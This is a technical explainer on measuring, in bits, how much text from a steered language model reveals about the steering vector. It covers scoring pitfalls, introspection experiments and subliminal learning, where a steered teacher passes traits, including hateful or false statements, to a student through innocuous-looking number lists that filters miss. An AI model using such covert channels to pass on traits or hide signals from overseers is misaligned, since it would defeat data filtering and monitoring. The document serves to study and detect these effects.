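The lower bound can't exceed log₂(L+1) bits, because the average includes p(y|v₀) as one of its L+1 terms and so can't be less than p(y|v₀)/(L+1). *Optimal experimental design* (2024), a review of these methods, therefore advises caution when the information is high or the sample is small. With 63 extra vectors, the bound can't exceed 6 bits, even if every text perfectly identified its concept among the 821.

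The upper bound has no such limit, and a strong vector may make it useless. If a text is 2²⁰⁰ times as likely under its own vector as under any other, and none of the extra draws is that vector, the score is at least 200 bits. The prior's entropy, 9.68 bits for 821 concepts, is then a much better upper limit. Such an experiment could report that the information is between 6 and 9.68 bits, and narrowing the range would require drawing more vectors.

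### Matching the scoring to the sampling

The probabilities in step 2 have to describe the process that produced the text. Otherwise the average is an estimate for a different process.

This mistake is easy to make with decoding settings. Suppose the program sampled with top-p, which keeps the smallest set of most likely tokens whose probabilities add up to at least p, and rescales them. With p at 0.85, vector 1 can produce only A and B in the three-word example, and vector 2 only A and C. Seeing B now proves that vector 1 was on, and the identity information rises from 0.365 to 0.778 bits. Scoring the same texts with the full distributions gives 0.628 bits, which is wrong for both top-p sampling and sampling from the full distributions. The scoring must also account for temperature. Because temperature acts before the softmax, dividing a text's total log-probability by it isn't enough.

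Cut-offs can also make the likelihood gap infinite. This happens if a steered text contains even one token that the unsteered model could never have produced under the same top-p setting. The text information stays finite, because a candidate with a probability of zero adds nothing to the mixture. For one set of comparisons, Oyama and colleagues used the ordinary settings of top-p at 0.95 and sampling from only the 50 most likely tokens. A text-information estimate from such texts would have to apply both limits again for every candidate.

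The vector also has to act at the same token positions in both runs. The model predicts the first token of the answer from the activations at the prompt's last token. If the program starts steering only when it processes the first generated token, the model samples that token without steering, and a scoring run that steers from the prompt's last token onwards will compute the wrong probability for it. If the experimenter steered only the prompt, the scoring run should do the same, so that the vector affects later tokens only through the altered keys and values in the cache.

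To catch most of these mistakes, the experimenter can record each token's log-probability during sampling and compare it with the token's later score under the same vector. The two should agree up to rounding error. The recorded log-probabilities are best used only for this check. If they replace the true vector's score in step 3 while the other candidates' scores come from a second run, any consistent difference between the runs will look like information about the vector.

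Filtering the texts after sampling changes their distribution, and this check can't detect the change. Suppose someone discards every A in the three-word example because it looks like a refusal. Before filtering, a word gave 0.278 bits about whether a vector was on. After filtering, B and C are equally likely both with some vector on and with none, so a word gives zero bits if there are equal numbers of steered and unsteered words. To correct the scores, the experimenter divides each text's probability by the share of texts that pass the filter under that candidate, which here is 0.8 with either vector and 0.2 without steering.

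Without that correction, the average score from step 3 is −0.32 bits, while the estimate based on posterior entropy is 0.278. The two methods agree on average when the scoring is right, so a clear difference between them suggests that the scoring is wrong. Poole and colleagues give an inequality, again from Barber and Agakov, which implies that the average score can't exceed the true information even if the probabilities in step 3 are incorrect. This holds as long as every candidate is in the sum and the scoring treats the true one no differently. The entropy-based estimate has no such guarantee, because an overconfident posterior can make it too high.

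### Rounding errors, long texts and confidence intervals

Many language models run in bfloat16, a 16-bit number format that can represent values between 16 and 32 only in steps of 0.125. If a weak vector shifts a logit of 20 by 0.1, rounding may therefore increase the shift to 0.125 or remove it. Errors also build up over a text. If each token's log-probability has an independent error of 0.05 bits, the total for 1,000 tokens will typically be off by 1.6 bits. Computing the last layer and the softmax in 32-bit precision helps reduce these errors. The experimenter can measure the remaining noise by scoring the same texts several times in different batches, with the vector's strength set to zero.

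For very weak vectors, an approximation avoids subtracting two large and nearly equal sums. *Minimally Invasive Steering of Language Models* (Entesari, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) adds vectors just before the final matrix that produces the logits, and shows that the KL divergence at one token, in nats, is then approximately half the variance of the logit shifts, weighted by the unsteered probabilities. Halving a weak vector's strength therefore cuts the divergence to about a quarter. The approximation gets worse as the vector gets stronger.

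Long texts also cause a statistical problem. The score from step 3 can't exceed log₂ K for K equally likely vectors, but it has no lower limit. A steered text that happens to look much more like text steered with another vector can score −50 bits and outweigh dozens of ordinary texts. Likelihood gaps can be extreme in both directions, and a few words usually provide most of the evidence, so the average may depend heavily on how often those words happened to appear. Oyama and colleagues dealt with extreme log-likelihoods by raising the lowest 2% to a common minimum. This is reasonable for drawing a map of models, but in an information estimate it introduces a bias of unknown size. The entropy-based estimate needs no such limit, because with a uniform prior each text contributes between 0 and log₂ K bits.

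How the estimate changes with text length is also worth reporting. The scoring pass already gives a log-probability for every token, so running totals give the estimated information in the first 10, 100 or 1,000 tokens.

Confidence intervals depend on what the experimenter wants to generalise to. Suppose there are 50 concepts with 100 texts each, and scores for the same concept tend to be similar. The average score varies between concepts with a standard deviation of 1 bit, and individual texts vary around their concept's average with a standard deviation of 1.5 bits. Treating all 5,000 texts as independent gives a standard error of 0.025 bits. For a claim about concepts in general, the correct standard error is 0.14 bits, because the sample contains only 50 concepts.

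Oyama and colleagues derive the same kind of formula for prompts. The variance of their estimate has one part that shrinks only with the number of prompts and another that shrinks with the total number of responses. If the total number of responses is fixed, the variance is therefore smallest when each prompt gets one response. For steering, this suggests dividing a fixed number of texts among more concepts and more prompts rather than generating more texts for each, although a longer list of concepts also raises the maximum identity information and the amount of computation needed for scoring.

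To calculate such an interval, the experimenter can average the scores for each concept and then resample those averages. Rebuilding the list of candidates from each resample would be a mistake, because the list would then contain copies of some vectors, and no text can distinguish a vector from its copy. If the claim is just about the 50 concepts in the experiment, only variation between texts matters.

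### The cost, and the lack of a published estimate

Scoring N texts once under each of K steering vectors and once without steering takes N(K + 1) forward passes, not counting generation. A scoring pass is much faster than generating a text because the model can process all the tokens of a finished text at once. For nine concepts, with 100 texts each and 900 unsteered texts, the total is 18,000 passes. For 821 concepts with ten texts each, estimating the identity information alone takes about 6.7 million passes. Scoring each text under only 64 vectors would reduce this to about 525,000, but the lower bound could not exceed 6 bits.

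If the steering vector is added at a single layer, the layers below it compute the same activations for every candidate vector. The program can run those layers once per text and repeat only the layers above, which saves almost half of the computation when the vector is added halfway through the network.

Researchers who plan experiments in other sciences can use far larger samples because their probabilities usually come from a formula. *Bayesian Experimental Design via Score Matching* (2026) computes both bounds with at least a million extra draws for each of 2,048 simulated outcomes. With a language model, the same settings would require about two billion forward passes.

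As of October 2026, there appears to be no published estimate of text information for text that a steered model wrote freely. The computation required doesn't explain this, at least for short lists of concepts. The closest measurement for steering is probably by Entesari and colleagues, who optimised a separate vector for every token position to make a model's answers score higher on a quality measure. The total KL divergence between the steered and unsteered next-token distributions averaged 47.5 nats (69 bits) per answer for their method and 303.9 nats (438 bits) for an earlier one, on 100 prompts with a 1.2-billion-parameter model.

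These totals are similar to likelihood gaps, but they also differ because Entesari and colleagues measured them on texts that the unsteered model had written. They point out that the KL divergence between whole texts requires texts from the steered model. The unsteered texts may never reach the passages where steering matters most. Entesari and colleagues also built new vectors for each prompt, so a reader had no fixed list from which to try to identify the vector used.

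Other work has used language models to estimate mutual information, but for different hidden variables. *An Information-theoretic Approach to Prompt Engineering Without Ground Truth Labels* (2022) chooses between prompt templates by the mutual information between the inputs and the model's outputs. *MOSAIC* (2024), a method for detecting AI-generated text, uses the information that the next token gives about which of several models is generating the text. If steering vectors replaced the models, this quantity would be one token's contribution to text information.

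One can also ask a language model for the probabilities in words. Woodrow and Piech (2026) tested this in *PromptNCE* on pairs such as "shove" and "push", where surveys show how often people give the second word in response to the first. The best rank correlation between the prompted estimates and the human data was 0.78. On two of the three datasets, the main difficulty was estimating how common a response is overall, which corresponds to the mixture in step 3. Anyone who can add a vector to a model's activations can normally also read its logits, so they can compute the mixture directly.

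## Why a particular reader recovers less than the text contains

A reader needs the model's weights, the candidate vectors, the prompt and the decoding settings to calculate exactly how probable each vector is given a text. Most readers lack at least one of these. A person who notices that a text keeps mentioning weddings may still miss that it uses one common word slightly more often than usual.

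### Usable information

Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, defined a measure of what a reader with limited computing power can learn. In one of their examples, an encrypted message contains as much information as the original, because someone with unlimited computing power could decrypt it, but an ordinary reader learns almost nothing.

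Their definition starts with a class R of allowed readers. Each reader f takes a text and gives a probability for every value of the hidden variable. Its loss is −log₂ of the probability it gave to the true value, so a reader who gave the true vector 87.5% loses 0.19 bits, and one who gave it 12.5% loses 3 bits. The uncertainty that remains after reading is the average loss of the best reader in the class:

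H_R(V|Y) = min over f in R of E[−log₂ f(v|y)]

H_R(V) is the same quantity for readers who don't see the text. The usable information is the difference:

I_R(Y→V) = H_R(V) − H_R(V|Y)

Xu and colleagues require that readers be free to ignore the text, which ensures that usable information is never negative. If R contains every possible function, usable information equals mutual information. In a steering experiment, the experimenter can tell every reader the prior, so H_R(V) is the prior's entropy. Usable information then can't exceed the text information.

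Suppose every text consists of two words, each either B or C. Under vector 1 the two words are always the same, and under vector 2 they always differ. One reader scores each word by how much more common it is in its position under vector 1 than under vector 2, then adds the scores. B and C are equally common in both positions under both vectors, so the total is always zero and the reader recovers nothing about which vector was used. A reader that checks whether the words match recovers the full bit.

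If a program replaces each text with "same" or "different", the reader that adds up scores can get the full bit too. Processing a text can therefore increase its usable information, although it can't increase the mutual information. *Data Checklist* (2024) explains that such processing makes existing information easier to use without creating any.

If one reader fails to find a trace of steering, another may still find it. Xu and colleagues saw a similar effect with methods that train a representation of personal data to hide a sensitive attribute, such as gender, from a neural network. On three datasets, the methods hid the attribute well from the kind of network used in training, but failed to hide it from other kinds.

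An experimenter can estimate usable information by training a reader on some texts, measuring its average loss on new ones, and subtracting that loss from the prior's entropy. On average, the estimate can't exceed the true usable information, because the trained reader can't do better than the best one in its class. The estimate can be negative if the reader is overconfident. The test texts must be new because a large network can memorise which vector produced each training text. The estimate is in bits for every reader, so different readers can be compared on the same scale. *Mecha-nudges for Machines* (2026) describes this as the key strength of the approach.

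### The same texts with different readers

Ardoin, Schäfer and Wunder (2026), in *LLM Self-Recognition*, compared two automatic readers on steered text. They added one of two random vectors to a middle layer of Llama 3.1 8B while it wrote. Both readers ran the finished text through an unsteered copy of the model and examined the activations at that layer. One checked which of the two vectors the activations pointed towards, and was right for 84.6% of texts. The other, a small neural network trained on labelled examples, was right for 99.1%.

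With equally likely vectors, Fano's inequality implies that the guesses contained at least 0.38 and 0.93 bits respectively. The texts were the same, so the difference comes entirely from the readers. Ardoin and colleagues couldn't identify obvious artifacts in the texts, so a person might have recovered very little, but they report no formal test with human readers.

A reader without the prompt can also miss much of what the text reveals. In another experiment, Ardoin and colleagues tried to tell a model's summaries of news articles from human ones by the probability the model assigned to them. With the prompt, this method ranked a random pair of model and human summaries correctly 99.2% of the time. Without it, the figure fell to 47.9%, about chance, while a classifier that used the model's activations still reached 99.2%. The hidden variable was who wrote the summary, not whether the model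 was steered, but scoring steered text without the prompt could fail in the same way.

A different language model can recognise a topic in steered text, but it can't calculate how a particular vector changed the probability of each word. The steered model has the weights needed for that calculation, but when it rereads the text with the vector off and answers a question about it, it doesn't compare the text's probability under every candidate vector. It has to infer the steering from the text alone, as a different model would, unless its cache still contains the effect of the vector.

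### From a confusion matrix to bits

Some readers give only their best guess, not probabilities. The experimenter can then build a confusion matrix, a table with a row for each injected concept and a column for each guess. The mutual information between concept and guess is

I(V;G) = Σ p(v,g) log₂ [ p(v,g) / (p(v) p(g)) ]

If the guesses come only from the text, this is a lower bound on the text information, by the data-processing inequality. Neuroscientists use the same formula to measure what nerve activity reveals about a stimulus. *Population coding strategies in human tactile afferents*, for example, treats the information in a decoder's confusion matrix as a lower bound on the information in the nerve signals.

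A confusion matrix can show much more information than accuracy does. For example, two readers might each choose among four concepts and be right half the time. If one spreads its wrong guesses evenly over the other three concepts, its guesses give 0.21 bits. If the other confuses only "cats" with "dogs" and "bread" with "cake", its guesses give 1 bit, because each one identifies the correct pair.

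Even the whole matrix can miss some of the information in the text. *A methodology for assessing the effect of correlations among muscle synergy activations* points out that muscle signals can rule out some movements without showing which movement is most likely. In the earlier three-word example, B suggests vector 1, C suggests vector 2 and A suggests neither. If a reader has to pick a vector every time, 80% of the guesses are right, and they contain 0.278 of the 0.365 bits. Letting the reader also answer "unsure" preserves all 0.365 bits.

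Combining matrices can also lose information. Suppose a reader always identifies "cats" and "bread" correctly with one prompt, but always swaps them with another. If the two concepts are equally likely, each prompt's matrix gives 1 bit, but the average of the two matrices gives zero. As *Hybrid Statistical Estimation of Mutual Information and its Application to Information Flow* (2018) notes, the information in a combined system can't exceed the weighted average for its parts.

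### Small samples make the figure too high

A reader who guesses at random provides no information. But in a small sample, some guesses will follow some concepts slightly more often by chance, and the formula counts this as information. *Bias-Corrected Estimators for Joint Entropy, Conditional Entropy, and Mutual Information* (2026) gives the average error for r concepts, s possible guesses and n trials as approximately

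(r − 1)(s − 1) / 2n nats

The error arises because entropy estimates from small samples are too low, by about (m − 1)/(2n), where m is the number of possible outcomes. Mutual information is H(V) + H(G) − H(V,G), and the last term has the most possible outcomes, rs, so its estimate is too low by the most. Because that term is subtracted, the mutual information estimate is too high.

With nine concepts and nine possible guesses, the error is about 0.51 bits for 90 trials and 0.05 bits for 900. For an 821-by-821 matrix, the predicted error would be 7.9 bits out of a maximum of 9.68, even with the 61,575 injected trials that Lederman and Mahowald ran on Qwen3-235B.

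Subtracting the predicted error works only when that error is small. *Intrinsic Information-Theoretic Analysis of ReLU Nets* (2026) tested this correction on samples that were small and large relative to the size of the table. The average correction was 0.114 bits in the best-sampled cases and 3.739 bits in badly undersampled ones, where some corrected values were as low as −3.169 bits. Mutual information can't be negative, so these values are clearly wrong, but other corrections can fail without giving an impossible answer. Magri, Whittingstall and colleagues (2009), in *A toolbox for the fast information analysis*, note that how well a correction performs depends on the statistics of the data.

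Another approach is to shuffle the data. *Rapid and long-lasting improvements in neural discrimination of acoustic signals* measured how well neural responses identified eight sounds, then randomly reassigned the sounds to the responses five times. It used the average information after shuffling as an estimate of the error to subtract from the original result. For steering, the experimenter would shuffle the concept labels among the texts.

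### Identifying nine concepts from the cache

*Latent Introspection* gives the most detailed measurement in bits of what a model can recover about an injected concept. Pearson-Vogel and colleagues steered Qwen2.5-Coder-32B at layers 21 to 42 only during a prewritten first exchange, so any later effect had to come through the cache. The prewritten reply was just a pair of braces. A second message then asked about the injection, and they read the next-token probabilities without generating any text.

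To test identification, the second message lists the nine concepts and "no injection" as ten numbered options. The model has to answer with a digit, and the order changes on every trial, so a vector that only makes the word "cats" more likely can't produce the right digit by itself.

The first message had 24 versions, each combining one of four descriptions of the experiment with one of five background documents or no document. One description was accurate, one wrongly stated that the researchers had finetuned the model's weights, one was vague and one was poetic. The documents included an explanation of how a model could access its earlier activations, a text on balcony gardening and meaningless filler.

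An accurate explanation isn't always the most helpful prompt. With the accurate description, adding the explanatory document raised the information about the concept from 0.61 to 1.05 bits, out of a possible 3.17. But the highest figure, 1.66 bits, came from pairing the poetic description with a document on the history of introspection in human psychology, which doesn't mention AI. With the poetic description, the document explaining the cache gave the lowest of the six figures, 1.21 bits.

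The results also vary greatly between concepts. The table below gives them for the accurate description with the explanatory document, where the total was 1.05 bits.

| Concept | Probability of this answer when injected | Average probability of this answer across all nine concepts |
|---|---|---|
| Programming | 99.7% | 43.0% |
| Truth | 95.6% | 32.1% |
| Love | 38.9% | 4.8% |
| Music | 11.8% | 6.3% |
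| Fear | 10.2% | 1.6% |
| Death | 5.9% | 10.7% |
| Creativity | 4.2% | 1.2% |
| Cats | 0.4% | 0.2% |
| Bread | 0.2% | 0.2% |

"Programming" is the most common wrong answer, even though it looks like the greatest success. If the nine concepts are equally likely and a program draws answers from these probabilities, the answer "programming" is right only 26% of the time, compared with 89% for "love".

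The table also shows how much more information a confusion matrix gives than accuracy alone. The correct answer has an average probability of 30%, which by Fano's inequality guarantees only 0.18 bits. The matrix gives 1.05 bits because the wrong answers also depend on the concept. The averages in the last column have an entropy of 2.06 bits, so knowing the concept removes about half of the uncertainty about the answer.

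These figures may not be typical of other concepts or prompts. In a LessWrong post about an earlier version of the study, vgel, Vaněk and colleagues say they picked the nine concepts partly because the model detected them well, and chose the layer that gave the best results. They consider their figures lower bounds on what is achievable, because they didn't optimise the list for identification. But 1.66 bits is the best of 24 results, so a new prompt would probably give less.

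The number of trials also affects the estimate. Nine concepts and ten random seeds give 90 combinations for each prompt. Drawing one digit for each could have produced a sampling error of about 0.5 bits, almost as large as the 0.61 bits the researchers found without a document. They used the full probabilities instead, which avoids this noise, although differences between the shuffled lists can still add some error.

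### What the 1.05 bits measure

Pearson-Vogel and colleagues calculated the 1.05 bits from the logit-lens readout at layer 62 of 64, not from text the model wrote. They first removed the "no injection" option and rescaled the remaining probabilities in each row of the matrix to add up to 100%.

This rescaling can make a large difference. Suppose that, whichever concept is injected, a model gives "no injection" a probability of 99%, the correct concept 0.9%, and the other eight 0.1% in total. After rescaling, the correct concept has 90%, and the matrix gives 2.40 bits. But a reader who sees the digit the model actually writes gets only 0.024 bits, because the answer is nearly always "no injection". (These probabilities are invented for illustration.)

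The rescaled figure is still useful as a lower bound, apart from sampling error, on what the activations at layer 62 reveal about which concept was injected. It isn't a lower bound on the information in the text, because the signal drops in the next two layers.

The model also did much worse without a list of options. Pearson-Vogel and colleagues couldn't get it to name injected concepts freely, though Claude models had done so. In *Small Models Can Introspect, Too*, a first write-up that Pearson-Vogel published under the name vgel, the prompt was a sentence for the model to complete with the injected concept. After an injection of "cat", the probability of that word peaked at about 0.5% in the late layers.

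### What a yes or no reveals

The yes/no question comes closer to a measurement of text information, because it uses the probabilities of the model's next word. With the accurate description and the explanatory document, those probabilities were 39.9% for "yes" after an injection and 0.8% without one, which average 20.35% if a fair coin decides whether to inject. The presence information in the answer is then

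H(0.2035) − ½ [H(0.399) + H(0.008)] = 0.729 − 0.519 = 0.21 bits

This assumes the program samples at temperature 1 and the reader sees only "yes" or "no". Without the document, the probabilities of 0.3% and 0.2% give less than 0.001 bits.

Even a bare "yes" can reveal something about which concept was injected. In vgel's first write-up, the probability of "yes" on a similar prompt was 53.1% when "cat" was injected and 20.2% when "bread" was. If one of these two concepts is injected at random, the answer provides 0.09 bits of information about which one it was.

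An injection might also make the model more likely to answer "yes" to any question. To test this, Pearson-Vogel and colleagues asked the model 34 control questions instead of the one about the injection. The answer was clearly no for sixteen, such as whether humans can breathe underwater without equipment, and clearly yes for eight. With the accurate description, injections changed the probability of "yes" on these by less than 0.2 percentage points.

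Probabilities near 0% or 100% barely move even when the underlying logits change a lot. vgel and colleagues report that the injection shifted the logits by 4.4 in favour of "yes" on the introspection question. The same shift would raise a probability of 0.001% to only 0.08%, so a general bias towards "yes" could go unnoticed. Log-odds are a better comparison. In vgel's write-up, the "cat" vector raised the average probability of "yes" on the clear "no" questions from 0.001% to 0.005%, a shift of about 1.6 in log-odds (imprecise because of rounding), compared with 5.0 on the introspection question. The effect was therefore much stronger on the introspection question, but part of it may have been a general bias.

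The other ten control questions were more sensitive to such a bias. Six had no clear answer, such as whether a calzone is a pizza, and four involved common misconceptions. With the accurate description, injections shifted answers to the misconception questions by up to 25.8 percentage points, in several cases more than they shifted answers to the introspection question. But with the explanatory document, they shifted answers to the introspection question by 39.1 points, more than for any of the controls.

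In a preliminary experiment, Pearson-Vogel and colleagues also injected a vector for misaligned behaviour. It raised "yes" by an average of 16.6 points on the questions with no clear answer but by only 2.0 points on the introspection question, so they did not interpret the increase as detection.

### Detection and identification across models

Prompts that made Qwen2.5-Coder-32B more likely to report an injection also tended to elicit more information about the concept. The correlation across the 24 prompts was 0.68. Pearson-Vogel and colleagues take this as a hint that the two abilities share a source, even though the model detected injections only at chance with the most informative prompt.

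The correlation did not reappear in two larger models, each with 80 layers and tested with three seeds. It was 0.23 for Llama 3.3 70B and 0.19 for Qwen2.5-72B. Randomly reordering the descriptions and documents would give correlations at least this strong 32% and 48% of the time, respectively. The larger models also gave less information about which concept was injected, at most 0.92 bits for Llama and 1.19 for Qwen, both at layer 78. With most prompts, Llama gave less than 0.6 bits.

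Qwen2.5-72B was nevertheless better than the 32B model at detecting injections. With the explanatory document and the accurate description, its accuracy was 88.6% when injected and control trials count equally, compared with 70% for the 32B model. Llama reached 75.2% without a document, but the explanatory document lowered its accuracy to 37.9%, largely because Llama then claimed to detect an injection in 97% of control trials.

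Llama's figures imply that it answered "yes" in about 73% of trials with an injection and 97% of trials without one. If the two kinds of trial are equally likely, a reader who believed its answers would do worse than chance, but a reader who knew these rates would gain an average of 0.09 bits per answer, because a "no" is good evidence of an injection.

Pearson-Vogel and colleagues acknowledge that their nine hand-picked concepts are not a systematic sample, and that the results depend on the prompt in ways they can't explain. They also did not test whether the model can distinguish a change to its activations from a change to its input, or identify the mechanism behind its answers. They accept Lederman and Mahowald's objection that readouts like theirs show that an injection's effects persist, not that the model recognises them. They do not claim to show that the model monitors its own states.

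## Traces of steering in text that looks innocuous

Text written by a steered model can reveal the steering vector even when the text is about something unrelated. In several experiments, models with a hidden preference wrote only lists of random-looking numbers. The lists looked innocuous to people and to other language models, but they contained enough information to give another model the same preference. Researchers could even reconstruct much of the steering vector from lists written by steered models.

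### Subliminal learning

Cloud, Le and colleagues (2025) found in *Subliminal Learning*, later published in *Nature* (2026), that a language model can acquire a preference from text that never mentions it. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) describe the procedure in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*. Experimenters tell a "teacher" model that it is obsessed with cats, using a system prompt, which is a standing instruction that comes before the user's messages. The teacher then continues lists of numbers such as "845, 778, 982", and the experimenters train a "student" model on these lists. When asked for its favourite animal, the student may reply "Purrfect! Cats, of course!"

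In *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*, Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-7B on lists from a cat-loving copy of itself. The trained model gave "cat" as its favourite animal 67.7% of the time, averaged over six training runs, up from 2.0% before training. To remove hints from the training data, they used Claude Haiku 4.5 to flag any list that might suggest cats, for example through the number 9 (for nine lives) or the character codes that spell "cat".

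According to Hu, Koyejo and Potts (2026), in *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization*, Cloud and colleagues showed that language models can't infer the preferred animal by inspecting the lists, although a student model trained on the same lists picks up the preference.

Most of the evidence may come from a small share of the tokens. *Towards Understanding Subliminal Learning* (Schrodi et al., 2025) points to "divergence tokens", where teachers with different preferences would choose different continuations. At most other positions, the prompt largely determines what comes next. *Token Entanglement in Subliminal Learning* (Zur et al., 2025) offers another explanation, that raising the probability of certain number tokens also raises the probability of an animal's name. But Schrodi et al. found that students still acquired the preference from data without those number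 tokens.

### One list and ten thousand lists

In the earlier definition of text information, the experimenter draws a new value of the hidden variable for each text. In subliminal learning, one choice applies to the whole dataset, which often contains 10,000 lists. A single list may reveal almost nothing about that choice even if it can be inferred almost completely from the dataset.

Once the hidden variable and the prompts are fixed, the lists are independent of each other. This gives the inequality

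I(V;Y₁…Yₙ) ≤ I(V;Y₁) + … + I(V;Yₙ)

The total also can't exceed the entropy of V. When each list gives only weak evidence, the total grows almost in proportion to the number of lists at first, then levels off as the reader becomes sure of the answer.

Suppose one fair coin flip determines whether the model is steered for all 10,000 lists in a dataset or for none of them, and steering raises the share of lists with some pattern from 50% to 52%. A single list then gives 0.0003 bits about the flip, and the best guess from it is right 51% of the time. A reader who counts the pattern in all 10,000 lists, and guesses "steered" if the share is above 51%, will be right about 97.7% of the time. The full dataset therefore gives at least 0.84 bits about the flip.

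Hu and colleagues tested how much biased text a dataset needs by replacing some of a prompted teacher's lists with unrelated numbers. As the share of biased lists rose, the student's preference for the animal increased, and the researchers' own method for recovering the teacher's prompt became more successful over the same range.

### Steering the teacher

In *Subliminal Steering*, Morgulis and Hewitt (2026) replaced the teacher's system prompt with a steering vector. They started each vector close to zero and added it at every token position in nearly all layers. They kept the model's weights fixed and adjusted the vector over 100 steps to make a chosen answer more likely after questions such as "What is your favorite animal?" They made vectors for nine animals and for eight harmful or false statements, such as "AI is superior to humans" and "Barack Obama is the CEO of Apple".

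The steered teacher then wrote lists of three-digit numbers at temperature 1. Morgulis and Hewitt used the highest steering strength at which its answers still fitted the task. They generated 40,000 lists and kept only those with 10 to 40 numbers, a consistent separator and no other content. Each student trained on 10,000 of the lists they kept.

The experiments used Qwen2.5-7B, DeepSeek-7B, Llama-3.2-3B and Phi-3-mini. When the teacher had a system prompt, only the Qwen students showed a clear preference for the animal. Steered teachers produced a stronger effect than prompted ones in all four models. Training on the steered teachers' lists also made the harmful or false statements more likely, though the probability of these statements remained fairly low.

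A student's answers are an indirect measure of what the lists contain, because the answers also depend on the student's own preferences and safety training. Morgulis and Hewitt therefore tried to find the vector itself.

### Recovering the vector

Vector recovery uses the original model, the prompts and the lists, but not the vector that steered the teacher. The procedure has five steps:

1. Fix the model's weights, and start with a new vector of tiny random numbers that acts on all layers.
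2. Run the model over the prompts and lists with this vector switched on, and calculate the average log-probability of the tokens in the lists.
3. Adjust the vector, its strength and its range of layers to make the lists more likely.
4. Repeat this in small batches, going through all 10,000 lists ten times.
5. Measure the cosine similarity between the result and the original vector.

The probability of the lists without steering stays the same throughout. The search therefore looks for the vector with the largest average likelihood gap.

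The table gives the cosine similarities for two of the models, calculated from Morgulis and Hewitt's results for each vector, averaged over four runs.

| Model | Animals: average | Animals: range | Statements: average | Statements: range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-7B | 0.75 | 0.59–0.86 | 0.73 | 0.48–0.91 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.67 | 0.49–0.84 | 0.63 | 0.16–0.97 |

Two random directions in a space of thousands of dimensions almost always have a cosine near 0. The same search on lists from an unsteered model also gave values near 0, so the similarity comes from the steering. The match is far from exact, since a cosine of 0.75 means an angle of about 41 degrees. The cosine also varies widely between vectors. For Qwen, it was 0.97 for "AI is superior to humans" but 0.16 for a statement that everything is hopeless and the world is going to end.

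Calculating a cosine requires the original vector. To interpret a recovered vector without the original, Morgulis and Hewitt added it to the model at strengths from 0 to 10 and asked the model short, neutral questions such as "Who are you?" GPT-4o read the answers and guessed what the vector stood for. A separate AI judge scored the guess from 0 to 3, with scores above 2 generally meaning that the guess was good enough to identify the original bias.

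For DeepSeek, eight of the nine animals scored an average of 3.00, and the eagle scored 2.88. Five of the eight statements also scored 3.00, but the one about hopelessness scored only 1.50. A higher cosine did not always make a vector easier to identify. DeepSeek's owl vector had a cosine of 0.59 and a score of 3.00, while a vector for a statement that normalises self-harm had a cosine of 0.87 and a score of 2.25. Some recovered vectors conveyed an attitude but changed its target. For example, with the vector recovered for "I hate immigrants", Qwen generated text expressing hatred of Chinese people.

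The number of bits a recovered vector represents depends on the prior. If the experimenter chooses one of the 17 targets with equal probability, perfect recovery gives 4.09 bits. If the experimenter instead chose a random direction in 4,000 dimensions, finding it with a cosine of 0.75 would take about 2,400 bits (the approximate formula for n dimensions and cosine c is ½n log₂[1/(1 − c²)]). The larger figure doesn't apply to this experiment because Morgulis and Hewitt trained their vectors to produce particular answers, so someone who knows how they made the vectors has far less to learn.

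The method works only for the kind of steering it assumes, a single vector added equally across neighbouring layers. It failed in preliminary tests on lists from teachers with system prompts. It also stalled or failed without one particular kind of 16-bit arithmetic. But in a simpler test, where the strength and layers were already correct, the cosine rose steadily as the lists became more likely. This supports the idea that the search found the vector through its effect on token probabilities.

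### Scoring the same lists with steering off and on

A system prompt can affect a model much as a steering vector does. Blank and colleagues calculated the average change that a cat-loving prompt made to a teacher's activations, and used it as a steering vector. Steering a model with this vector while it wrote numbers, without the prompt, passed on some of the preference to students. When they kept the prompt but removed this direction from the teacher's activations, students acquired almost none of the preference.

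Training on the teacher's lists also shifted the student's activations in a similar direction. Blank and colleagues call this steering vector distillation, in which a student trained on a steered model's text learns to act as if it were steered with the same vector.

They also scored a cat-loving teacher's lists with the original Qwen2.5-7B in three conditions. Loss is the average negative log-probability per token, and the conversion to bits assumes it is in nats.

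| Scoring condition | Loss | Improvement over no steering (bits per token) |
|---|---|---|
| No steering and no system prompt | 0.727 | 0 |
| Vector on | 0.682 | 0.065 |
| Cat-loving system prompt | 0.586 | 0.203 |

The vector reduced the loss by 0.045 nats per token, or 6.2% of the unsteered loss. This is about a third of the reduction from the prompt itself, though the vector acted at only one position, just before the model's answer.

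The figure of 0.065 bits is an average likelihood gap that measures how much closer the vector brings the model's predictions to the teacher's. It is not a KL divergence, because the teacher that wrote the lists was prompted, not steered.

Blank and colleagues did not repeat this comparison with a random vector of the same length, so it doesn't show how much of the 0.065-bit improvement is specific to cats. They expected vectors for different traits to overlap considerably, since they calculated all of them from number prompts. After they subtracted the average across traits, teacher and student vectors for the same trait were still similar, while those for different traits mostly had cosines near 0.

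They did use random vectors to steer other teachers. Students trained on the resulting numbers gave similar steered lists a higher probability than the original model did. Their activations also moved towards the random vector, with a cosine above 0.5 at the steered layer. Steering can therefore leave evidence in a list of numbers even if the vector doesn't stand for any concept.

### Scoring with the wrong model

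A steering vector's effect on numbers depends heavily on the model. Blank and colleagues made vectors for the same ten traits in Qwen2.5-7B and OLMo-3-7B, which come from different developers. Each model then scored both models' text, with and without its own vector for the trait. The vectors reliably reduced the loss on text from the same model. But when OLMo scored Qwen's numbers, OLMo's vectors increased the loss.

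Similarly, Qwen students trained on OLMo's lists did not acquire a preference for cats, dogs or tigers, and neither did OLMo students trained on Qwen's. Within the Qwen2.5 family, lists from the 7-billion-parameter teacher raised the preference for cats by 65.7 percentage points in a copy of that teacher, but changed it by between −3.7 and +0.7 points in four models of other sizes.

Anyone who scores a steered text with the wrong model may therefore find no evidence of steering even when the text contains plenty. In the earlier three-word example, vector 1 makes B more likely and vector 2 makes C more likely. Suppose the scoring model does the reverse, so its vector 1 makes C more likely and its vector 2 makes B more likely. For text written under vector 1, the average likelihood gap would then be −0.12 bits per word instead of 1.565, and the identity score would be −1.32 bits instead of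 0.365.

The text still contains the full 0.365 bits per word. Scores from the wrong model, like those from any incorrect probabilities, can't on average exceed the true identity information if they treat every candidate alike. So a high score is still good evidence of a trace, but a low or negative score may only reflect the choice of model.

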